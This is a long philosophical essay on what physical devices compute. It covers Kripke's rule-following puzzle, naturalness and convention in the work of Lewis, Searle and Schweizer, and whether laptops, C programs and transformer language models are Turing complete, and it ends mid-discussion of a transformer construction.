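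Guardo's question can also be asked about a single gate. Suppose an AND gate will switch 10¹⁸ times and then wear out, leaving its output always low. We can describe it as computing AND and then breaking, or as computing a function that equals AND for the first 10¹⁸ operations and is always 0 afterwards. Both descriptions fit everything the gate will ever do. The second is less strange than quus, because in real chips the current gradually displaces metal atoms in the wiring until a connection fails, and the laws of physics explain this failure just as they explain the switching.

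They also support the more limited claim that, as long as the gate's parts keep their present arrangement, its output is high only if both inputs are. This claim doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, and it covers operations that never take place. By combining many such claims, we can explain why the adder outputs 8 for 3 and 5 and predict its output for other pairs. But physics gives no reason why the parts *should* keep their arrangement, and without one we can call the wear a change but not a malfunction.

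### Are some functions more natural than others?

Perhaps the machine computes multiplication rather than nultiplication because multiplication is the simpler function. Kripke briefly considered this reply and objected that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that if the measure was a human one, the sceptic could ask what people meant by it.

The philosopher David Lewis avoided the second objection by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, whatever people think of them. Having one unit of electric charge is perfectly natural. Being green is less natural, and being green before a certain date and blue afterwards is less natural still. Adding isn't perfectly natural either, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", he wrote in 1983, because it means doing one thing with small numbers or another with large ones. In his view, someone whose behaviour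 fits both is therefore adding.

Burgess compares this idea to cutting a diamond. The cutter taps a small part of the surface, not very precisely, but the stone splits along a plane that runs all the way through it. Similarly, a few imperfect sums might single out an infinite function if the world already contains the right divisions. Burgess admits that he can respond only with an incredulous stare, and he asks whether Kripke could offer something more substantial. Lewis introduced natural properties to explain similarity and laws of nature, and Boghossian sees no obvious sense of "natural" that applies to both physical properties and mathematical functions.

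Some objections to Lewis apply only to people. For example, a person usually knows what she means by "plus" without comparing the naturalness of different functions, and it is hard to see how she could know this if Lewis were right. This objection doesn't apply to a calculator, because a calculator doesn't have to know what it computes.

Lewis's idea plausibly explains why a single gate computes AND rather than a function that changes after 10¹⁸ operations, because AND is more natural. But naturalness doesn't help us choose between AND and the OR we get by reversing the labels, because their tables are equally simple. Its implications for the 8-bit adder are also unclear. Ordinary addition might be more natural than addition modulo 256, but it fits only just over half of the possible inputs, whereas addition modulo 256 fits them all. To choose between them, Lewis would have to say how to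 weigh naturalness against fit.

Naturalness also doesn't distinguish the fuse from a thin piece of ordinary wire. The two behave alike, so every function that fits one fits the other and is equally natural for both, but melting is a failure only for the wire. Even if we could use naturalness to identify which function a device computes, we couldn't use it to identify what the device is for.

### The definition of a computer

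*Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (Buechner 2018) turns that argument against the standard definition of a computer as a physical machine for performing physical computations. Buechner imagines that at every step a machine either goes on normally or breaks down in one particular way. A breakdown for one function may be normal operation for another, so each possible sequence of events fits some function. The number of sequences doubles with every step, reaching 1,048,576 after 20 steps. Users can stipulate which function they want the machine to compute, but Buechner finds it hard to say which users have the right to do so. He also denies that the difficulty is an ordinary lack of evidence that further tests might remove. He concludes that unless someone solves the problem, we may never know what computers are.

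This conclusion seems too strong. We can know that something is a computer if we know that it performs some computation, even if we don't know which of several nearly identical functions it is supposed to compute. A chip outputs 182 for 13 and 14 whether it multiplies or nultiplies. Manufacturers can also measure how often a chip departs from multiplication, because they have already specified the function to compare it with. Buechner's difficulty concerns the word "for" in the definition. The people who make and buy a factory chip can say what it is for, but if a chip fell from the sky, we could measure its departures from any function we liked and still not know which of them were malfunctions.

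## Can a physical computer be Turing complete?

Even a laptop that never broke down would differ from a universal Turing machine, because its memory has a fixed size. A memory of 16 GiB, for example, has 2³⁷ bits, which can form 2 to the power of 2³⁷ patterns, a number with about 41 billion digits. The disk and processor add more bits, but the total number of states is still finite, so the laptop is a finite automaton. No finite automaton can check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, so it seems to follow that no laptop is Turing complete.

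*Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, defended the opposite view by quoting at length from an essay of the same title. Two commenters disagreed.

### Counting steps

One of them, β-redex, gave a short proof that a closed computer, which receives nothing from outside, is much easier to predict than a Turing machine. Suppose *n* bits record the computer's complete state, and each state determines the next. There are only 2ⁿ states, so after 2ⁿ steps the computer has either halted or returned to an earlier state. In the second case, it will repeat the same loop forever. For example, a computer with two bits might go from 00 to 10, then to 01, then back to 10. It is still running after four steps, so it will never halt. We can therefore count steps to find out whether any given program on a closed computer will halt. No general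 method can determine this for all Turing machines.

The proof doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the checker has to be larger than the machine it checks. To check the laptop, the checker would need 2³⁷ bits for a copy of the laptop's memory and about as many for the counter.

Buying more memory raises the limit, but physics seems to set a final one. The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) estimates how much computing all the matter in the universe could have done since the Big Bang. A system's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second, and its entropy limits how many bits it can store. Lloyd arrived at 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits, or on about 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information too. The larger number of bits comes from the Bekenstein bound and the holographic principle, which together limit the information in a region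 by its surface area. *The Observer World* (2026) gives similar figures for the observable universe, 10¹²² bits and 10¹²¹ operations.

*Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* points out that these limits rise as the universe ages and more of it comes into view. But if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, nothing beyond a certain horizon can ever reach us, and the paper associates about 10¹²² bits with that horizon. Lloyd warns that the estimates involving gravity are provisional, because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity. Still, any finite limit supports β-redex's conclusion that nobody could build a Turing complete computer in our universe.

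The same estimates make the step-counting test look much less practical. A memory of 51 bytes, enough for a short sentence, has 2⁴⁰⁸ possible states, or about 7 × 10¹²². That is more than the number of operations the universe could have performed. We can therefore decide "in principle" whether the laptop halts only if we imagine having far more time than there is. The laptop has finitely many states whether or not anyone can run the test, but the test relies on an idealisation as extreme as an endless tape.

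### What the description leaves open

According to the essay, a Turing machine needs memory with no preset limit, which is a weaker requirement than infinite memory. Its tape could start short and gain a square whenever the head reaches the end, much as Rapaport proposed stapling on squares. The essay concludes that a machine is Turing complete if its *description* sets no limit on its memory, even if physics does.

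Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, makes the same argument and adds that finite automata are idealised too. An automaton with seven states can find the remainder when a number of any length is divided by 7. It reads the digits from the left, and if the remainder so far is *r* and the next digit is *d*, the new remainder is that of 10*r* + *d*. For 365, the remainders are 3, then 1 (from 36), then 1 (from 15). A real chip doing this would eventually wear out or run out of energy, so some numbers are too long for it. If we include such limits in its description, the chip is a table with finitely many entries rather than a finite automaton. Akhlaghpour asks why a limit on memory should count against Turing machines if limits on time and energy don't count against finite automata.

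The essay's main example is counting. Suppose a machine receives a row of strokes and must output the number of strokes when the row ends. A short program can do this for rows of every length by adding 1 to a total for each stroke and using another digit whenever the total needs one. A finite automaton with 1,000 states can't do it even for all rows of up to 1,000 strokes. There are 1,001 such rows, including the empty one, so at least two of them leave the automaton in the same state, and it gives the same answer for both. An automaton with more states can handle these rows, but every finite automaton fails on some longer rows.

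The example supports the essay less than it seems to, because counting takes very little memory. A counter with 408 binary digits could count every operation in Lloyd's universe. An automaton with 2⁴⁰⁸ states would therefore count any row of strokes that anyone could ever produce, and its behaviour would not distinguish it from a Turing machine. The program has the advantage that it also covers rows longer than anyone will produce, and we can write it without first choosing a limit.

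The other commenter, jbash, objected in more detail that every particular computer will fail at some computations that a Turing machine can carry out, and that one can't simply attach more memory. The 6502, a processor from the 1970s, can't use more than 64 KiB because its addresses are too short. jbash agreed that the programming language Lisp is Turing complete, but said that no Lisp system on a physical computer is, since a program that keeps adding items to a list will eventually crash. He also thought that a useful sense of "can" has to take efficiency into account. Cryptography, for example, depends on what an attacker can't do in the time available.

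Noosphere89 replied that the real question was whether the same code would still work if we increased the computer's memory, time and reliability. He came to think the disagreement was largely about definitions. He also conceded that if there are only finitely many atoms, we could redescribe any computer as a finite automaton, although we would then need new software whenever the limit changed.

jbash is right about particular computers. If a program runs out of memory on one laptop and succeeds on a larger one, that shows the program works, but not that the first laptop could have finished. The appeal to descriptions also depends on which description we use. A list of the processor's instructions may set no limit on memory, but a full circuit diagram of the laptop includes the memory chips, whose bits we can count. Akhlaghpour could answer that the relevant description is the one that determines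 which problem the machine solves, and that a sorting program still sorts after we replace the memory chips. That is a good reason to leave the chips out when we describe the program, but not when we say what the laptop can do.

### The device, its design and a supply of memory

Much of the dispute disappears if we say what we are calling Turing complete. The term may apply to a particular device as it stands, the design or language it implements, or a device together with some way of adding memory.

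A laptop as it stands is not Turing complete. It isn't even a linear bounded automaton, a description that *What's the difference between a computer and a rock?* considers. A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine that can't leave the stretch of tape its input occupies, so it gets more memory when its input is longer, whereas a laptop's memory is fixed.

Languages don't have this limitation. *Programming Paradigms, Turing Completeness and Computational Thinking* (2020) gives the main requirement for a Turing complete language as the ability to describe unbounded computations over unbounded values. Python meets this requirement because its rules don't limit the size of whole numbers or the length of lists. Those rules would be the same even if every computer that runs Python had only a few megabytes of memory.

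A device can be extended with external storage. Suppose the laptop has a disc drive and someone sits beside it with two piles of discs. When the screen shows "left", she puts the current disc on the left pile and inserts the top disc from the right pile, or a blank one if that pile is empty. When it shows "right", she does the reverse. The discs now form a tape, and the laptop reads and writes whichever part is in the drive. It never has to number the discs, so the length of its addresses doesn't limit how many it can use. As long as blank discs keep arriving and nothing breaks, the laptop can carry out the computation of any Turing machine. The person does none of the computing, since a simple robot could follow the same two instructions.

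Blank discs wouldn't help the 8-bit adder, which has no way to request one and always gives the same output for the same two inputs. So the laptop and the adder really do differ, even though both are finite, and engineers can establish this by examining them. The laptop will not receive discs forever, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we can extend a digital computer's memory, but not indefinitely. The claim is only that the laptop, as it is already built, would continue correctly if it did keep receiving them.

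We also have to limit what we may add to a device. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian 2026) discusses families of circuits in which each circuit handles inputs of one length. It remarks that nobody concludes much from a 32-bit adder's failure to add 40-bit numbers, since another circuit in the family can add them. But suppose the circuit for inputs of length *n* always outputs 1 if program number *n* stops and always outputs 0 if it doesn't. Each circuit is trivial, yet the family solves the halting problem, because there doesn't have to be a procedure for designing the circuits. If we could extend a device with any part we liked, almost any device would count as more powerful than a Turing machine. Allowing only blank discs avoids this, because they contain no answers.

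A chemistry robot shows how easily these claims are confused. In *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025), Gahler, Thomas and colleagues made a robot simulate Turing machines by pumping coloured liquids between vials. Eight vials form the tape, each empty or filled with orange, blue or green liquid. Another eight mark the position of the head, and two more record the state. A camera reads the colours. The robot added 5 and 3 in binary and ran a three-state Turing machine that writes six 1s in a row and then stops.

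The same paper argues that the robot's programming language became Turing complete when it gained steps that depend on a measurement. That claim is about the language, whereas the vials can represent only about 8.4 million combinations of tape, head position and state. The sum of two three-digit binary numbers takes up the whole tape. Gahler and colleagues acknowledge that a physical version has to be limited in size. With more vials, and pumps to reach them, the same method could handle longer numbers.

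Akhlaghpour uses the idea of extension to look for universal computers in living cells. The usual models of neural networks have a fixed number of variables, so they can't gain memory during a computation. A strand of RNA can, because enzymes can lengthen it without changing the rules of the computation. He shows that a few rules for cutting and joining RNA would be enough for universal computation. No one has found such a system in nature, but looking for one would make no sense if every finite object counted as equally limited.

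### Pointers in C

The distinction between a design and a device is less clear in the programming language C, because some limits on memory are part of the language. A C program finds things in memory with pointers, which on a typical laptop are 64 bits long and can distinguish 2⁶⁴ bytes, or about 18 billion billion. Another version of C could have longer pointers, but in each version the length is fixed before the program starts. If a program can reach memory only through pointers, it has finitely many states even on an imaginary computer with infinite memory. It might escape this limit by using a file that it moves through one step at a time, as the laptop does with the discs.

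Programmers usually ignore the limit on memory. *A Two-Phase Infinite/Finite Low-Level Memory Model* (Beck, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem this causes in C, which lets a program turn a pointer into an integer and back. If there are infinitely many pointers but only finitely many integers, some conversions must fail, or different pointers must become the same integer.

We could avoid this by admitting that memory is finite, but that makes it harder to improve programs automatically. Suppose a program asks for a large block of memory, never uses it and then prints a message. A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the processor, might delete the request to save space. The deletion is always safe if memory is infinite, but with finite memory the original program might always run out before it printed anything, so deleting the request would change what the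 program does.

Beck and colleagues therefore use two models, one with infinite memory and integers large enough to match every pointer, and one in which memory and all integers are limited in size. A compiler makes most of its improvements to a program under the infinite model, then translates the program for the finite one. They proved, using software that checks proofs, that the only new behaviour this translation adds is running out of memory. They worked with a large part of LLVM IR, a language that compilers commonly translate C into.

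C is Turing complete under the infinite model, since a program can build a list of any length, but not if it has 64-bit pointers and no other storage. A laptop running a C program isn't Turing complete in either case, although it can be part of an extendable system that is. People may mean different things by "C is Turing complete", but once they specify which, the answer follows from the rules of the language or the construction of the machine.

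### Unlimited memory or feasible amounts?

The proof about the two models also suggests when we may reasonably ignore a memory limit. Until memory runs out, the program on the laptop does something the unlimited version could also have done. When memory runs out, the program typically stops with an error, whereas the 8-bit adder outputs 44 for 200 and 100 with no sign that anything is missing. So it is safer to treat a laptop running Python as if it had unlimited memory than to treat the adder as if it had a ninth wire. β-redex makes the related point that people can usually predict when a program will run out of memory, so a model without that limit works well for most real tasks.

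But the model also places no limit on how long a computation can take. In 1935 the logician Paul Bernays gave 67 to the power of 257⁷²⁹ as an example of a number too large to have any concrete meaning for actual calculation, yet a Turing machine can compute it in finitely many steps. Ladha and colleagues examine the proposal to replace "computable" with "feasibly computable". One version, strict finitism, accepts only numbers that people could reach in practice. The philosopher Michael Dummett objected that the feasible numbers have no stable boundary, because if *n* is feasible then surely *n* + 1 is too, which would make every number feasible.

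The standard alternative is the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, which identifies feasible computation with computation in polynomial time. It avoids Dummett's objection because it considers how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, rather than dividing individual numbers into feasible and infeasible. Which tasks count as feasible is also fairly independent of the machine. If an idealised version of an ordinary computer takes *T* steps, a Turing machine with several tapes needs at most about *T*³, so a task that takes polynomial time on one takes polynomial time on the other. The thesis partly answers jbash's demand for a sense of "can" that includes efficiency.

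This is only a partial answer. An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but it would need about 10¹³⁰ steps for an input of only 20 symbols, ten billion times as many as Lloyd's universe could have performed. Ladha and colleagues reply that useful problems rarely stay so slow. The best methods for linear programming, a common type of planning problem, have improved from roughly *n*⁴ steps to roughly *n*²·³⁸. They describe this as an empirical argument and concede that what counts as feasible varies with the task. The trillionth Fibonacci number has about 694 billion binary digits, five times as many as fit into the laptop's memory. Yet most people would consider Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) feasible to compute, since each is the sum of the two before it.

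Polynomial time is also uninformative about a single closed device. The device has only finitely many possible inputs, so some fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. Feasibility in this sense, like Turing completeness, is therefore a property of programs and languages, or of devices that we can extend. Whether a particular laptop will finish a task by tomorrow depends on its actual speed and memory, which we have to ignore when we ask whether any program could solve a problem at every size.

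### What counts as "finitely many"?

The definition of a computable function requires a result after finitely many steps, and one might doubt whether "finitely many" has a single meaning. The usual axioms of arithmetic are true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of larger collections, called non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" greater than all the ordinary ones. Take a program that searches for a contradiction in these axioms and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops. But Kurt Gödel showed that the axioms can't prove that it never stops, so there is a non-standard model in which it "stops" after one of the extra numbers of steps. Someone who counted that number as finite would disagree with us about which programs stop.

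A common reply uses Stanley Tennenbaum's 1959 theorem. If the elements of a non-standard model can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, then no Turing machine can compute the model's addition, however we assign the numbers. Defenders of the reply argue that people can add, so the numbers they use must be the ordinary ones. A sceptic will answer that "compute" here means "compute in finitely many steps", and the meaning of that phrase is in dispute. Defenders can respond that the meaning is fixed by what people do when they add, however they describe it, but this brings back Kripke's question about what their behaviour determines.

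The worry makes no difference for physical computers. Every non-standard model contains the ordinary numbers and gives the standard result for what any program does within 10¹²⁰ steps. A non-standard model can give a different result only for programs that never stop in what we understand as finitely many steps.

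## What can agreement among users settle?

The owners of a laptop can't enlarge its memory by agreeing that it has more. They can agree to read a high voltage as 1, though, so agreement seems to decide at least part of what the laptop computes. To find out which part, we need an exact definition of convention. David Lewis gave the standard one in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it in full. According to Lewis, a regularity in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation is a convention if it meets five conditions:

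1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform to it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Some incompatible regularity would have served too: everyone would prefer that everyone conform to that one, provided that at least all but one did.

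These conditions must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

### The engineers' game

Suppose one engineer designs an adder and its keypad, another designs the display, and they can't talk to each other. Each has to decide whether high voltage means 1 or 0. The table shows what the first and the second engineer gain from each combination of choices.

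| | Display: high means 1 | Display: high means 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Adder: high means 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Adder: high means 0** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If their choices differ, the display is wrong and the calculator doesn't sell. Each of the two matching combinations is a Nash equilibrium, because neither engineer can gain by switching alone, and the two combinations are equally good. If the engineers regularly read high as 1, they meet Lewis's fourth condition because each wants to keep doing so as long as the other does. They meet the fifth because each would be just as happy to read high as 0 if the other did.

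The engineers can't choose between the equilibria from the payoffs alone. Lewis borrowed an answer from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station, which somehow stood out. The engineers might similarly pair the higher voltage with the higher digit, and after a few successes they could rely on precedent.

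A convention therefore doesn't have to begin with an agreement. Bennett, in *The Meaning-Nominalist Strategy*, regards this as a crucial feature of Lewis's analysis. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that people can even follow a convention without knowing that there is an alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. By the same reasoning, an engineer who has never thought of reading high as 0 may still be following a convention.

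The two equilibria are equally good only before anyone builds the chip. A chip that adds when high means 0 needs a slightly different circuit in its rightmost column. Suppose the engineers have already built the ordinary chip and then both switch to reading high as 0. Their choices still match, but the display now shows 9 for 3 + 5. Their agreement doesn't remove the extra 1, so they have to change the circuit or go back to the old labels.

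### Does computing depend on an observer?

Searle's view that computation is relative to an observer gives people a much larger role than choosing labels. He argues that a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody claims that one could be made out of pigeons, whereas anything counts as a computer if someone can treat its states as 0s and 1s. He grants that we might discover a pattern of events in a brain that matches a run of the text editor vi, but he holds that the pattern is a computation only if "some agent" interprets it as one.

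The words "some agent" require only one interpreter. Searle writes that when people buy computers, each user supplies the interpretation. If he is right, computing depends on people but doesn't require them to agree with one another.

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, concludes that physical computation is a conventional kind, not a natural one. A natural kind, such as gold, is a group of things that belong together however people classify them. Schweizer accepts the simple mapping account, on which a rock carries out countless computations. He classifies the account's mappings as useful or useless, rather than true or false, depending on whether they give us answers we didn't already have.

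Schweizer argues that a computation needs no particular causal structure. As an example, he writes out the run of a Turing machine that adds 1 to a number written as a row of 1s. Given two 1s, the machine moves right to the first blank square, prints a 1 there and returns to the start of the row, so 2 becomes 3. Each line shows the tape after one step. No line causes the next, because the writer produces them all, but we can still check the sequence against the machine's rules. Schweizer marks his students' logic proofs in the same way, without asking what went on in their brains.

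This shows that we can check a record without knowing what produced it, but not that just anything could have done the computing. If the row had been longer, the writer would have written different lines, but a photocopy of the page would have stayed the same.

Schweizer also asks how many sums a device must be able to do before it counts as adding. A calculator that accepts only six digits can't add a million to a million, and every machine has some such limit, so he thinks how much is enough depends on our purposes. The cut-off may well be arbitrary, but choosing it doesn't change which sums a particular calculator can do, just as choosing where "tall" begins doesn't change anyone's height.

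He accepts that some descriptions of this sort are objective, such as whether some tissue does the work of a kidney, because filtering blood is a physical effect. He argues that a computer's inputs are different because they are symbols, which need an interpreter. But an adder has physical effects too, and it is just as objective whether its rightmost output goes high when exactly one of its two rightmost inputs is high. The contrast with kidneys therefore shows only that people supply the numbers, since they don't supply the way the outputs depend on the inputs.

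Schweizer compares computing with chess. A player who is about to lose can throw his opponent's queen out of the window without breaking any law of nature, but he is no longer playing chess. The rules of chess are a different kind of convention from the engineers' labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andrei Marmor argues that the rules help define what chess is rather than solve a coordination problem. If computing depended on conventions of this kind, there would be no computing without them. But the rules explain the moves in a chess game because the players know and follow them, whereas an adder's outputs fit the table for addition modulo 256 because of how its parts are connected, and would do so even if nobody knew the table.

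### Devices without a community of users

Suppose a castaway builds an adder out of bamboo pipes to keep track of her supplies, and decides that a full pipe means 1. She has nobody to agree with, but her decision does everything that the engineers' convention did. She knows how to enter 3 and 5, and because she intends the device to add, a leaking pipe is a malfunction. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that the choice of a logic was conventional, seems to have believed, like Poincaré, that one person could establish a convention alone. If we use "convention" only for groups, as Lewis does, her labels are not a convention, but they work just as well.

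She also doesn't have to choose the labels first. Suppose rain runs through the pipes overnight and leaves a mark in every pipe it fills. In the morning she can choose her labels and read the marks as a sum the pipes have already worked out. The labels are too simple to have done the adding, unlike the map that makes Putnam's rock a traffic light. Searle could say that the pipes computed relative to her interpretation, even though it came later. But then her interpretation is much like a unit of measurement, which she could also choose in the morning and apply to the night's rainfall.

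An evolved organ has no designer and, it seems, no user. Searle concludes that a visual system, considered in itself, no more computes the shape of an object than a nail computes how far to go into a board. Some philosophers reply that evolution can take the designer's place, because an organ has whatever biological function natural selection favoured among the organism's ancestors. Schweizer reports this view and rejects it. Searle quotes a 1959 study of nerve cells in frogs that fire when a sharp edge moves into their field of view and stops. On the evolutionary view, if frogs with such cells caught more flies and left more offspring, a cell that no longer fires is malfunctioning, whatever anyone thinks about it.

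Schweizer objects that this projects a purpose onto a blind process. He argues that certain traits caused their owners to leave more offspring, but that this implies nothing about how later cells *should* behave. He may be right about "should", but a defender of the view could rely only on the difference between cells that still have the effect selection favoured and cells that don't, which is a matter of historical fact.

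Evolution can even solve the engineers' problem. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has studied games in which a sender's signal has to produce the right response in a receiver, and has applied them to organisms from bacteria to apes. In one model, strategies that do better than average spread through a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in some of these games the population almost always arrives at a working code, and that chance differences at the start determine which one. The players don't have to expect or know anything about one another. If one nerve cell controls another, selection could match the second cell's response to the first cell's signal, whether that signal is firing or falling silent. Selection wouldn't settle which of these stands for 1, but a frog can catch flies without that being settled.

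A machine found without a maker, like the one Kripke imagined falling from the sky, has no history of selection either. As Preston reconstructs Searle's argument, we could never discover that such a machine computes independently of anyone giving it that role. But one person with a voltmeter could discover a lot about it. Suppose it has sixteen input wires and eight output wires. If she tries all 65,536 patterns of high and low, she may find that it behaves exactly like the 8-bit adder. She then knows that anyone who reads high as 1 can use it for sums up to 255, that anyone who reads high as 0 will get totals 1 too high, and that no labels will make it a multiplier.

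All this is true before anybody uses the machine. But she can't find out whether 44 is the right output for 200 and 100 or a sign that a ninth wire has broken off. If she starts using the machine to add up prices, her intention will make 44 an error from then on, whether or not anyone else agrees.

### Correctness and the community

The castaway and the finder can settle what counts as an error only if they can intend their machines to add. Kripke's puzzle about "plus" puts this in doubt, because nothing about a person seems to make it true that she means addition and not quaddition. Kripke offered what he called a sceptical solution on Wittgenstein's behalf. It accepts that no such fact exists about the castaway considered alone, and describes when people may say that someone means addition. Her answers must agree with the community's in enough cases, especially simple ones, and her mistakes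 must not be bizarre. Answering 126 to 68 + 57 would be an ordinary slip, but answering 5 would suggest that she means something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this practice is useful when we buy five apples, because it helps us find grocers who will go on counting as we do.

Under the sceptical solution, users don't have to agree about what a particular calculator computes if its designer intended it to add. But we are entitled to attribute that intention to her only because she uses "add" as the rest of us do.

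One objection is that a community is finite too. If eight billion people each did one sum per second for a hundred years, they would do about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ sums, which is only about a quarter of the possible pairs of numbers with up to ten digits. And no one is disposed to answer sums that are too long for any brain. So everything the community says and is disposed to say fits both addition and a version of quaddition with a high enough limit.

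A whole community can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who consistently forgets to carry, and so gives 28 as the answer to 19 + 19. If everybody made this mistake, their answers would agree, but they would all be wrong if they meant addition.

These objections are very damaging to the theory that "plus" stands for whatever function the community is disposed to compute. They do less damage to the sceptical solution, which only describes when people may say that somebody means addition and doesn't define the right answer as the one most people give. But for that reason it also doesn't explain what makes 38 the right answer when everyone says 28.

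Paul Boghossian and others have argued that the sceptical solution is incoherent. The test of agreement is itself a rule for using the sentence "She means addition". If there are no facts about whether people comply with rules, there is no fact about whether we apply this test correctly. We might be following a variant of it that gives different results after a certain date. George Wilson tried to avoid this problem by accepting that there are facts about meaning, but holding that what people mean is settled only over time, as they go on using their words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one objection is that this view may amount to subjectivism, which would leave too little difference between being right and seeming right.

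### Sentences and sums that no one will use

Lewis met a similar difficulty when he tried to explain language by convention. In his theory, a language assigns each of its sentences the conditions under which it is true. A group uses a language if its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in it, meaning that they avoid uttering sentences that are false in it and expect others to do the same. But *Meaning Without Use* (Lewis 1992) points out that almost all the sentences of English are more than a million words long, and nobody will ever utter them. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer objected that two languages could agree on every sentence people use and differ greatly on the rest. People would be truthful in both, because they never utter the sentences on which the two differ.

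Lewis first replied that people can trust a sentence they don't expect to hear. They only have to think that someone is more likely to utter it if it is true than if it is false, however small both probabilities are. John Hawthorne objected that for very long sentences both probabilities are exactly zero, so neither is higher. Lewis denied that they are zero, because people would rather bet that someone will utter a certain thousand-word sentence than a certain million-word one. But he gave up his reply for another reason. If somebody did utter a complicated million-word sentence, we would suspect her of trying to set a record or delay a vote. We wouldn't take her words as evidence that the sentence was true, so the two probabilities are about equal.

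Lewis's final answer was extrapolation. Use determines the meanings of the sentences people use, those meanings determine the rules of grammar, and the rules determine the meanings of all other sentences. But many sets of rules fit the sentences people use. One set might include the rule that any expression with more than forty occurrences of the word "cabbage" means that God is great. Lewis calls such a grammar bent, and holds that extrapolating means continuing by straight rules. He relied on much the same distinction when he argued that adding is more natural than quadding. He admits that this approach has a drawback, since anyone who uses straightness to explain meaning can't then explain straightness as what is easy to express in our language.

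People agree on the answers to many short sums and on a method that works column by column. As with long sentences, they have no separate convention for each pair of trillion-digit numbers, and they don't need one. If "+" stands for addition, arithmetic determines the last digit of such a sum, whether or not anyone works it out. Convention matters only to whether "+" stands for addition or for some bent function that agrees with addition on short sums. If Lewis is right, our practice with short sums settles this too, because there is only one straight way to continue it.

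The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a related problem for the idea that logic is true by convention. People can't stipulate infinitely many truths one by one, and they must already use logic to derive them from a finite number of stipulations. The maker of the 8-bit adder doesn't have this problem, because she can print a table of the outputs for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. But she still relies on her customers to read the table the same way next year.

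The economist Robert Sugden makes a similar point about precedent, which can guide people only if they extend it in the same way. Engineers who have always read high as 1 have also conformed to the rule "read high as 1 until 2040 and as 0 afterwards". That rule doesn't occur to them, and they never agreed to reject it. Agreement therefore depends on shared habits of extrapolation, and people can't have acquired all of these by agreement.

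Lewis also considers the possibility that a bent grammar is written into people's brains. He thinks that long sentences would still have their straight meanings, because otherwise every question about their grammar would be a risky guess about the hidden workings of the brain. Similarly, suppose a calculator contains a hidden component that makes it output 5 for one pair of twenty-digit numbers, which nobody will ever enter. By Lewis's reasoning, "+" still means addition for that pair, so 5 would be the wrong answer, but an engineer who opened the calculator would find that it would output 5. Extrapolation extends the standard by which we judge the calculator without changing how the calculator behaves. For numbers too long for the calculator to accept, we have a standard but no behaviour to judge by it, which is why Kripke could say that a multiplying machine fits nultiplication equally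 well.

### Three claims about agreement

Someone who says that computing is a matter of agreement may mean that agreement fixes the labels, that it selects one of the functions a device supports, or that it makes the device compute at all.

Agreement settles the labels when different people make parts that have to work together, as in the engineers' game. The engineers don't need to discuss the labels, because shared expectations are enough. A person who works alone can choose her own labels.

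Agreement can also select a function. If one firm uses the 8-bit adder for addition modulo 256 and another uses an identical one to add up prices, an output of 44 for the inputs 200 and 100 is correct in the first firm and wrong in the second. Both judgments can be plainly true even though they rest on convention, as can the statement that somebody owns her house. But neither firm can select multiplication, and a single buyer could have made either choice alone.

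The claim that agreement makes a device compute at all has much less support. Searle and Schweizer require an interpreter, but not several who agree. Suppose everyone vanished. Banknotes would no longer be money, but a machine that counts the balls in two trays and drops the total into a third would go on doing so until it broke. If we define "compute" so that only a device with a user computes, the machine would have stopped computing, but one person reading its trays would be enough to make it compute again.

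## Are language models Turing complete?

A laptop by itself is a finite automaton, but with an endless supply of blank discs it could carry out the computation of any Turing machine. Language models raise the same question of what counts as part of the system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are provably Turing complete, but notes that these models have trouble keeping track of changing information. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite automaton. The two results are compatible because they describe different systems.

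A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Its layers then revise these vectors using attention, an operation that forms weighted averages of the vectors at different positions. The network uses the revised vectors to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program then picks one token by a separate rule, such as taking the most probable, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces a token that means "stop". The network accepts only a fixed number of tokens at once, called its context window, so if the text grows longer, the surrounding software has to select what the network receives.

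### Unlimited precision

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) shows how to build a transformer that imitates any given Turing machine. Each of the transformer's outputs records the machine's state and the symbol under its head at one step. The transformer has no tape, but it can work out what the tape would hold from the record of earlier steps. The first layer applies the machine's rules to each step so far to get the symbol written and the direction moved. The next layer uses the moves to calculate where the head was at each step. The last layer finds the last step when the head was on the square it is about to scan, and copies the symbol written there. For example, if the head has moved right, right and left, it is back on the square where it wrote during its second step.

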